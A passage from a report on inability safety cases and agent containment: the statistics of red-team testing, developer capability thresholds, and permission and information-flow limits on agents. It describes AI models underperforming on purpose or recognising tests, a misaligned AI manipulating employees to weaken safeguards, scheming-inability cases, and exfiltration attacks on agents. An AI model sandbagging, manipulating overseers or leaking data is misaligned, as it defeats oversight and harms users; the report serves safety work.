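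Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will miss some strategies and is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a given task. They recommend leaving a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the task, so that a moderate improvement would not make it dangerous.

The argument requires all six premises to be true. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%. Clymer and colleagues still think an inability argument can be strong for a weak system. But they expect it to fail for systems that could automate half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

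### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) details how a developer might argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

The paper first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can design a test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so for novel attacks the developer has to monitor events after release and be ready to withdraw the AI model. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical skills uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively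 as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. Developers should examine the risk models with the easiest attacks first, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer needs to know how apprentices and non-experts perform on the same exercises without the model. The developer then tests the model alone, with hints from a person, or in a human uplift experiment, which measures how much better people do with the model's help. The claim holds if none of these arrangements lets a non-expert match an apprentice.

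How hard testers should try depends on the attacker. Modest elicitation may be enough for a risk model about amateurs, while one about a well-funded state requires the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and training. Goemans and colleagues list defeaters at every stage:

| Stage | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Harm happens faster than the developer can respond; the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw the model |
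| Risk models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | Testers have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly; combined scores may miss how skills interact |
| Elicitation | People hide better techniques; attackers have better training data, or the examples don't suit the model; a sudden jump in ability lets a model evade fine-tuning |

Conservative thresholds can offset some gaps in the evidence, such as undisclosed elicitation techniques, but not others. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues simply assumes that poor effort and deliberate underperformance are the only ways to miss an ability. They also say that perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases is uncertainty about completeness, including whether a developer has found every relevant risk model. An inability argument therefore doesn't need a complete list of abilities, but it still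 needs a sufficiently complete list of ways to cause one harm. That list is shorter, and a red team can search for missing entries.

Completing the template for the best models of 2026 would be hard, because they rarely fail even the longest of AISI's short-form cybersecurity tasks.

### Arguing from a missing skill

A developer can argue that a system lacks a skill that a harmful activity requires, instead of testing the activity or something close to it. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) call this an indirect inability argument in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. They consider an AI system that manipulates a company's employees into weakening its safeguards. They suggest that the system would need awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and an understanding of what other people believe and want. A system that does badly enough on tests of these skills would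 be unable to manipulate anyone effectively.

The argument that an agent can't manipulate people because it lacks the necessary skills seems weaker than a direct argument, because it also assumes that the list of skills covers every way to manipulate someone. Strength in one skill may also make up for weakness in another. For example, a system that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

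Google DeepMind used a similar structure in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and that Gemini did not have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases make it doubtful that expert stealth is necessary, because in each one a single bad change got past ordinary checks and caused enormous damage. Both were accidents, however, so they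 don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would escape notice.

Using Spera's closure, we can call a skill necessary for an outcome if the outcome is no longer in the closure when the agent starts without that skill. The outcome stays in the closure if the agent can get the skill from somewhere else or reach the outcome without it. For example, the choir's agent needs mental arithmetic to work out averages only if it has no code interpreter. Similarly, a search engine can supply missing knowledge, a scaffold can supply a plan, and a second model or a helpful user can supply nearly anything else.

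An indirect argument about an agent therefore has to cover every tool, model and person that might supply the missing skill, which is difficult if the agent can find new tools while it runs. For example, a language model's poor planning is weak evidence that an agent built on it plans badly if the agent's scaffold includes a separate planner. The argument is more convincing if testers gave the agent the most likely substitutes and it still failed.

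### What 300 failures can exclude

The premise that the system fails the proxy tasks is partly a matter of statistics. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

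If an agent fails in all 300 of 300 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is about 1%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test cannot exclude a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 successes if the agent made a million attempts in use. The agent would have to fail three million times in a row to bring the limit down to one success per million attempts.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule's formula uses only the number of patients, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly it looked for side effects.

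Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to safety tests of AI models. Excluding a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts, which seven of the eight public test suites in the study exceed. Excluding a rate of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 attempts, and the largest suite has 2,100. Kaur concludes that existing tests can support claims about common behaviour but have far too few attempts to support claims about rare behaviour. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of requiring 99% confidence that the success rate on each manipulation task is below 0.1%. Meeting that standard would take 4,603 attempts without a success, and each would need a human participant because the target of manipulation has to be a person.

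### When the attempts are not independent

Tests often consist of a few tasks reworded many times, and an agent that fails one version will probably fail the others. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per task and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 300 attempts were ten versions each of 30 tasks and *ρ* was 0.1, they would count as about 158 independent attempts, and the limit would rise from 1% to 1.9%. If *ρ* was 1, they would count as only 30, and the limit would be about 10%. The correction is approximate, but any *ρ* above 0 raises the limit.

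If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after reading the last reply, they count as one attempt because they all follow a single approach. A second attempt would have to start afresh, ideally with a different expert. Every attempt can also fail for the same reason, such as a bug that cuts off the agent's instructions or a model that recognises the test and holds back. More repetitions would then lower the calculated limit without adding any information about the ability.

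The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real requests to chatbots. On two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The comparison doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attackers' requests, because no large public collection of those exists.

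Counting failures also doesn't show how good the testers are at finding the ability. They can measure this by running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability, called a positive control. Suppose a procedure succeeds on 90% of models that have the ability and falsely appears to succeed on 10% of those that lack it. A tester who began with even odds and saw one failure should put the chance that the model has the ability at 10%. If the procedure falsely appeared to succeed on 85% of models that lack the ability, the same failure would lower the chance only to 40%.

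According to Kaur, developers often build suitable control models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models could serve as positive controls for elicitation, though they may be too easy to unlock.

### No significant difference

Human uplift experiments can also be too small to show that an agent doesn't help people. Suppose 20 people who have never composed anything try to write a short motet with the choir's agent, and 20 others try without it. Six succeed with the agent and three without. A standard test would find no statistically significant difference, but that wouldn't show that the agent gives novices no help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with the agent to 40 points higher, so the agent might be useless or might help a great deal.

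Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. The alternative, called equivalence testing, is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then test whether the true difference is smaller. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends this method to researchers in the life and natural sciences.

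If the choir treated a gain of less than five percentage points as negligible, it would need about 280 people in each group to rule out a larger gain with 95% confidence, even if both groups succeeded 15% of the time. A small study that finds no gain is therefore weak evidence of inability, and choosing the threshold after seeing the results would weaken that evidence further.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

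Each kind of evidence excludes something different and lapses for a different reason:

| Evidence | What it can exclude | Main assumption | What would end its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on tests | Regular success on similar tasks with similar effort | The testers drew out nearly all of the agent's ability | A better prompt, scaffold or tool, or a larger budget |
| Failure after fine-tuning | Abilities hidden by refusals, poor prompts or simple forms of underperformance | The examples suit the model, and it can't resist the training | Better examples or a new training method |
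| Failure by skilled people using the agent | Success by users with similar skill and time | Real users are no more able or determined | A more expert user, or a published technique |
| Failure on much easier tasks | Success on the hard task, with room for some improvement | Anything that can do the hard task can do the easy one | A success on the easy task, or a tool that makes it unnecessary |
| No better than a weaker system in wide use | A large increase in what people can already do | The older system has caused little harm, and the comparison covers the right tasks | A tool the older system lacks, or news of harm from the older system |
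| The model's internals | Abilities that its design rules out | Researchers understand the relevant mechanism | A change to the model, or a tool that does the job for it |
| A missing object or piece of information | Every outcome that depends on it, however skilled the model | It has no substitute, and the agent can't obtain it | Somebody supplies it |

Failure on a much easier task seems to be especially strong evidence that an agent lacks an ability, because the agent could be somewhat more capable than the test showed and still lack it. But tasks that are easier for people aren't always easier for AI models. GPT-4o solved Lu and colleagues' logic puzzle but failed their three-step arithmetic, so a tester who used the arithmetic as an easier version of the puzzle would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o couldn't solve the puzzle. Failure on the easier task is stronger evidence if every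 known way of doing the harder task includes the easier one as a step.

Comparing an AI system with one already in use avoids the question of what either can do in absolute terms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI systems have no reliable standard to meet, so developers argue that they are no worse than an existing system, which may never have passed a formal safety check. Small increases can also add up. If a developer accepts each new version that scores no more than 5% higher than the last, the tenth could score 63% higher than the original. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

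In a few cases, a model's internals can prove that it lacks an ability. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design prevents it from processing sound, whatever the prompt. An agent built on GPT-2 could still answer a spoken question if it had a tool for turning speech into text. Nobody can yet tell from a model's design that it can't plan or compose a motet, because no single identifiable part provides those skills.

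A missing resource is the only kind of evidence in the table that stays valid when the model improves, provided the agent can't get the resource. The choir's lost attendance sheet meets this condition if no copy exists, but an internet connection doesn't, because someone might grant the agent one. Balesni and colleagues warn that such arguments become harder to make as systems become more autonomous, since a system might acquire what it lacks without its developer intending it to.

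Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they depend on different assumptions. If an agent fails a set of tasks, fails them again after fine-tuning, and fails them with an expert's help, all three results depend on the tasks being good proxies for the ability. In their review of the DeepMind case, Barrett and colleagues found that its tests of stealth were less independent than one would expect from their number. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use.

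### A claim that someone can check

The same review found that the DeepMind case didn't specify whether "AI model" meant the model alone or included tools, scaffolds and long-term memory. For an agent, that leaves most of the claim undefined. Lee and colleagues recommend that claims state their context and their assumptions about capability. Kaur provides a form for recording the number of independent attempts, the positive control and the resulting limit.

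If the choir had done the necessary work, it could write:

> Version 4 of this model, with a file reader, an offline interpreter and a messaging tool, cannot reliably compose an eight-part motet that our conductor would perform. We fine-tuned it on 200 motets and allowed up to 50 tool calls per run. It failed in all 300 independent runs on requests collected from our singers. The same procedure succeeded in 27 of 30 runs with a model that we know can compose such motets. We are 95% confident that the success rate on requests like these is below 1%. This claim expires on 1 March, or earlier if the model, the tools or the permitted number of calls changes.

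Another tester could try to refute this claim by getting the agent to write one good motet under the same conditions, then measuring how often it can do so. "The agent can't compose" would be much harder to test, because it leaves out the standard of quality, the help allowed and the number of attempts.

The expiry date of a claim that an agent lacks an ability depends on how far the agent fell short. If the agent can't yet write four bars of music, the claim can reasonably last longer than if it almost finished a motet. Barrett and colleagues criticise the DeepMind case for giving neither a period of validity nor the observations that would end it, especially since developers are trying to improve some of the skills it describes as missing. Lee and colleagues add that many companies build their agents on another company's model, which may change without notice. Such a company can't tell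 whether its claim still holds unless it can keep using a fixed version or repeat the tests after every update.

A claim may also expire too late to prevent harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company that uses a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The agent's abilities might grow before the claim's expiry date, and the company might take time to notice and respond. Even if it then switched the agent off, code the agent had already written would still be running in robots the company had sold.

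## What have developers said their agents cannot do?

In February 2025, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was not capable enough to need the company's stricter safeguards. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards without having decided whether the model needed them. OpenAI and Google took similar precautions that summer. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each acknowledged dangerous abilities that they had not found in earlier models, and most of the abilities they still denied were more extreme.

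### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards. The threshold at issue in May 2025 concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains that the policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. A developer that follows this rule can therefore avoid the stricter safeguards only with a convincing argument that the model lacks the ability.

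Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models describes tests that included trials of how much a model helped people, attempts by experts to get dangerous assistance, and automated questions and tasks. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would provide the kind of help described in the threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under its ordinary standard. Anthropic also kept the option of relaxing the safeguards on Opus 4 if later tests put the model below the threshold.

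OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could do research in many steps, operate a browser, run code with limited network access and open a user's files in services such as Google Drive. In the published summary of its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The summary lists the agent's tools but not which of them the model had in the biology tests, so the tests may have underestimated what the agent could do.

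Google followed in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model had reached an early-warning level for help with the same four kinds of weapon, and Google added safeguards while it investigated whether the model had also reached the more serious level.

A developer who says "we cannot rule it out" is claiming little about the model. If the choir's conductor cannot rule out that the agent could write a motet, the agent may compose well or badly, and the conductor may have asked it only once. The wording changed during 2025 probably both because models were improving and because the tests were too weak to exclude much. The best evidence that models were improving is that developers later stated that some of them had the abilities.

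### From High to Critical in a month

The fastest such change concerned cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy has a level called Critical, above High. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical.

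On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach the Critical level. The company released it widely but planned to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first.

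The Critical level describes an agent, because a model that only writes text cannot carry out an attack without human help. Ruling out that level therefore requires testing the model with tools. Testers also need to know which tools the model actually had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models had internet access by mistake.

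### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background produce and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that its models are below CB-2. In June 2026, it described this judgement as much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model has CB-1 abilities and places it below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". The company revised its threshold for novel weapons between June and September, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so the two judgements may not refer to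 exactly the same threshold.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The judgement also covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same model with stronger safeguards. The commentator Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants used the model on one of two research scenarios, and in each, at least 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

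These results show that the model helped a great deal, but Anthropic bases its case for inability on the quality of the plans. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. Participants also reported serious problems with the tools they used with the model and with the surrounding product, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. Under METR's guidelines, failures of this kind that have an easy fix would count as spurious, so the feasibility scores may be somewhat too low.

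An automated test of Mythos 5.1 raises a similar doubt. On one computational biology task, the model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool calls and a million tokens. AISI found that success on cybersecurity tasks kept rising up to 50 million tokens. Biology may be different, but a score at a single small budget can't show whether it is.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion because he thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement crossed the threshold. But he doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened, and he wants to know how high a result would have counted as crossing. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell how far below the threshold the model is, or how long the claim is likely to remain true. Unlike Anthropic, Mowshowitz thinks the model has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research.

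### Comparisons and hidden abilities

Some claims of inability rely on an earlier assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Relying on the earlier assessment saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the two models have similar strengths. But a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger at one task, so the comparison is more convincing if it covers the specific ability in question.

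The *Risk Report* also argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities that a model might use without its developer noticing. The first limitation it lists for this part of the analysis is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Other limitations are that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. An honest argument that a model can't do something probably has to admit limitations like these, but nobody has calculated how likely they are to make the conclusion wrong.

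### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI's ratings of its models have changed less in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both of its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, but rated only Astra High in AI self-improvement.

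Several newer tests are not limited to named dangers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and testers grade accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI says scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate", so the second test measures a general ability because OpenAI can't list everything that ability might lead to. A further test, by the company Sequitur Research, had the model carry out simulated laboratory work, and so examined what the model could do as well as what it knew.

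The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside tester, describes a mixture of gains and losses in biological abilities compared with earlier models, "rather than a distinct step change". SecureBio had access to a version without biological safeguards, so refusals were less likely to hide an ability. It also found that an early version, with only its external filters switched off, rarely refused one set of harmful requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The exchange took less than three weeks, which shows that a developer can change what a model refuses to do much faster than it can establish what the model is unable to do.

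### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

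This does not show that the models gave no help. Because so few novices succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, which would have doubled a novice's chance of finishing. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

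The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners many times more successful at laboratory work. Anthropic and OpenAI were taking precautions at that time to keep their models from helping novices, so they may have acted before the danger existed. But the trial did not test planning or obtaining materials, where advice might matter more.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. A newer model might help considerably if the novices failed because the advice was wrong or hard to follow, but better advice might still make little difference if they mainly lacked manual skill. The trial also has almost no bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams, not beginners.

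### Limits that fell and limits that held

Four of these claims have a later counterpart from the same company:

| Ability | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known weapons (Anthropic) | February 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need stricter safeguards | September 2026: Claude Mythos 5.1 has this ability |
| Critical cyberattacks (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol was below this level | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra reached it |
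| Replacing the expertise needed for new weapons (Anthropic) | June 2026: Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold | November 2026: Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below it |
| Critical biological capability (OpenAI) | July 2025: OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High | November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra was still High |

The first row is only approximate, because Anthropic's thresholds changed during that period.

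The later positions don't prove the earlier ones wrong, since each concerns a different model. Sonnet 3.7 may well still lack the ability. But by May, the February 2025 judgement was out of date as a description of what Anthropic's models could do. Anthropic had warned that models in the near future might need the stricter safeguards.

The two limits that held are also less secure than they look in a table, because the evidence in each case is that the developer repeated its tests and reached the same conclusion. To refute either limit, someone would have to draw out the ability from a model that its developer had placed below the threshold, and few outsiders have the access, expertise and legal permission to try.

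### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, gives more detail. Signatories must use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, or of being misled by one that underperforms on purpose. They must match the effort that realistic attackers could put into elicitation. They must also test the model with a scaffold and tools that match its expected use, so a developer that plans to sell an agent with a browser should test it with one.

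The code also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what a model can do. Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing abilities nobody has thought of. It commits a developer to searching but sets no target for how much of the model's behaviour the search must cover.

Signatories must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The DeepMind case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not describe those conditions.

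California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and to summarise the results when they release a new model. The law does not specify how hard testers must try to draw those abilities out. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore be breaking the law if it said its model lacked an ability but had good reason to doubt that, though an honest mistake after weak tests might be allowed.

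The European rules and the Californian law both start from harms and work back to the abilities that could cause them, so neither requires a complete list of what a model or agent can do. Under the European code, developers consider four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and look for others. California defines a catastrophe by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. This sensibly keeps the task finite, but an agent can comply with every rule while most of its abilities remain unrecorded.

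### What developers disclose about agents

These duties mostly apply to the companies that train large models, but many other companies sell agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Thirteen could work with very little human involvement, but developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of these.

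A company may have run tests without publishing them, so the index measures only what companies disclose. Still, a customer who wants to know what one of the other nine highly autonomous agents cannot do will at best find a system card for the underlying model, and the tests in that card may have used different tools or none.

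## Can an agent's reach be bounded without listing its abilities?

A customer can limit what an agent's actions affect even without being able to find out how capable it is. The choir does this with a messaging tool that reaches only the secretary. Security engineers have set limits like this for decades, and researchers have recently adapted them to agents that choose their own steps.

### Granting only what a task needs

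*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this rule works together with *complete mediation*, in which trusted software checks every request against a policy before the request takes effect. If some route to a file bypasses the check, the file's permissions no longer limit what the agent can do to it.

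Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the permissions an agent needs depend on how it does the task. The choir's agent could average attendance in its offline interpreter, or it could upload the files to an online spreadsheet. Both would give the same figure, but the upload needs an internet connection and discloses the files to another company. If the developer lets the agent choose the upload and then grants exactly the permissions the upload requires, the agent ends up with more permissions than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang recommend looking first for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions already granted, and asking the user for more only if there is none.

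*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* applies least privilege to the list of tools shown to the model. An agent summarising an email doesn't need a tool that deletes emails, so the software hides that tool. A risky tool appears only when the task requires it and the system has recorded an authorisation, such as the user confirming a recipient. In the paper's tests, this kept unauthorised risky tools hidden from the agent. The protection failed when text that the agent had read could create the authorisation, and it was not designed to stop an agent from misusing a tool after genuine authorisation.

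### What permission settings change

A permission setting's name is a poor guide to what it limits. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and determined which ones the rules of three coding agents allow. They also counted the participants each outcome requires, including the agent and any person or second model that must approve. These counts don't depend on the model's skill. The table gives some of the results.

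| Agent and setting | Possible outcomes | Possible without anyone's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default mode | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | 76 | 69 |

OpenCode's plan mode restricts the tool for editing files but leaves the agent a shell, a tool that runs typed commands. Those commands can also edit files, so the restriction removes none of the 537 outcomes. Gemini's plan mode takes away the shell, which removes 476 outcomes.

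Requiring approval barely reduces the number of possible outcomes, but it prevents the agent from bringing some of them about alone. Giving Codex full access adds only two possible outcomes, but the agent can then bring about all 599 without approval. An approval rule therefore limits the agent only to the extent that the person approving understands the request and sometimes refuses.

### Authority through references

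In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described a way of organising permissions that later developed into the object-capability model. In this model, a program can act on an object only if it holds a reference to that object, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and carries the right to use it. (Computer scientists call the token a "capability", which doesn't refer to the program's skill.) A program may start with some references, and it gets another when it creates an object. It can get any others only from a program that already holds them and can communicate with it.

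This gives a simple upper bound on the agent's reach. If we draw a line between each program and everything it holds a reference to, and no chain of lines connects the agent to the choir's bank account, then the agent can never get access to the account, however many new files or helper programs it creates. No algorithm can decide for every system how far access rights will spread, but this test is quick because we assume the programs will share everything they can, instead of working out what they will do.

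References also help with the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the choir's messaging tool could send to any address and took the address as text, anyone who could influence that text could choose who received the message. If the agent instead holds only a reference to the secretary's mailbox, no one can redirect the message by changing the text.

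But an agent that properly holds references to both a confidential file and a mailbox can still copy the file into the mailbox. Preventing this requires limiting where the data may go after the agent has read it.

### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where data with that label may go. *SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of rule that matter for agents, confidentiality rules that keep sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to see it and integrity rules that keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. Under a confidentiality rule, the choir could label its notes on singers' health "committee only" and its attendance figures "all members". A report that drew on both would be labelled "committee only".

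The rules are hard to apply inside a language model because anything in the prompt may influence anything the model writes. To be safe, the system has to give each output every label in the prompt. After enough steps, everything carries every label and the agent can hardly send anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

The two standard exceptions are declassification, which releases selected confidential data, and endorsement, which allows selected untrusted data to influence a protected action. Someone has to decide when to allow either, and a bad decision defeats the limit. Developers can reduce the need for exceptions by giving the sensitive tools to separate agents, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that such changes could not fully prevent the loss of usefulness.

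### Budgets of permitted destinations

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and gives each piece of data a budget instead of a degree of secrecy. The budget is the set of places the data may still go. Each entry combines an action with a scope, such as writing files in one particular folder.

In their main example, an agent prepares a summary for managers. It reads a confidential salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a mailing list. The agent has permission for each of these calls, but together they would send salary data to people who should not have it. A simplified version of the budgets looks like this:

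| Step | Budget |
|---|---|
| Read the salary file | {screen} |
| Fetch the industry figures | {screen, email} |
| Summarise both | {screen} ∩ {screen, email} = {screen} |
| Email the summary | Blocked, because "email" is not in {screen} |

The agent can still show the summary on the user's screen. In general, if a tool *t* turns the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into a new value *y*, the budget of *y* is

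*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that anything produced by the tool may have. Before data leaves, the software checks that the destination is in the budget of everything that contributed to it. If the owner of the salary data wants to email the summary anyway, the system can issue a signed token that permits that one request and works only once.

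The software also keeps a budget for the whole prompt, because the model may reuse anything it has read. After the agent has read the salaries, the software would block even an email about the weather. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, the software wrongly blocked 45%. Resetting the prompt's budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

An intersection can't contain anything missing from one of its sets. Jiang and colleagues use this to prove that if the software sends data to a destination without a token, the data from every contributing source was allowed to go there from the start. The proof covers chains of any length, so nobody has to check the 3.5 billion ways to order twenty calls to three tools. In Spera's model, two harmless capabilities can combine to produce a forbidden one, but combining values in ChainCaps can only remove permitted destinations.

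Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, running each task three times per model. An attack succeeded if restricted data reached a forbidden destination or helped to authorise an action there. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, and the models still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. Only Qwen 3.5 had no successful attacks with ChainCaps, but its 168 attack runs can at best exclude a success rate above about 1.8%.

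The remaining successes don't contradict the proof. Most fell into a few categories, including tasks where the agent ran scripts or shell commands whose effects the software could not fully monitor.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

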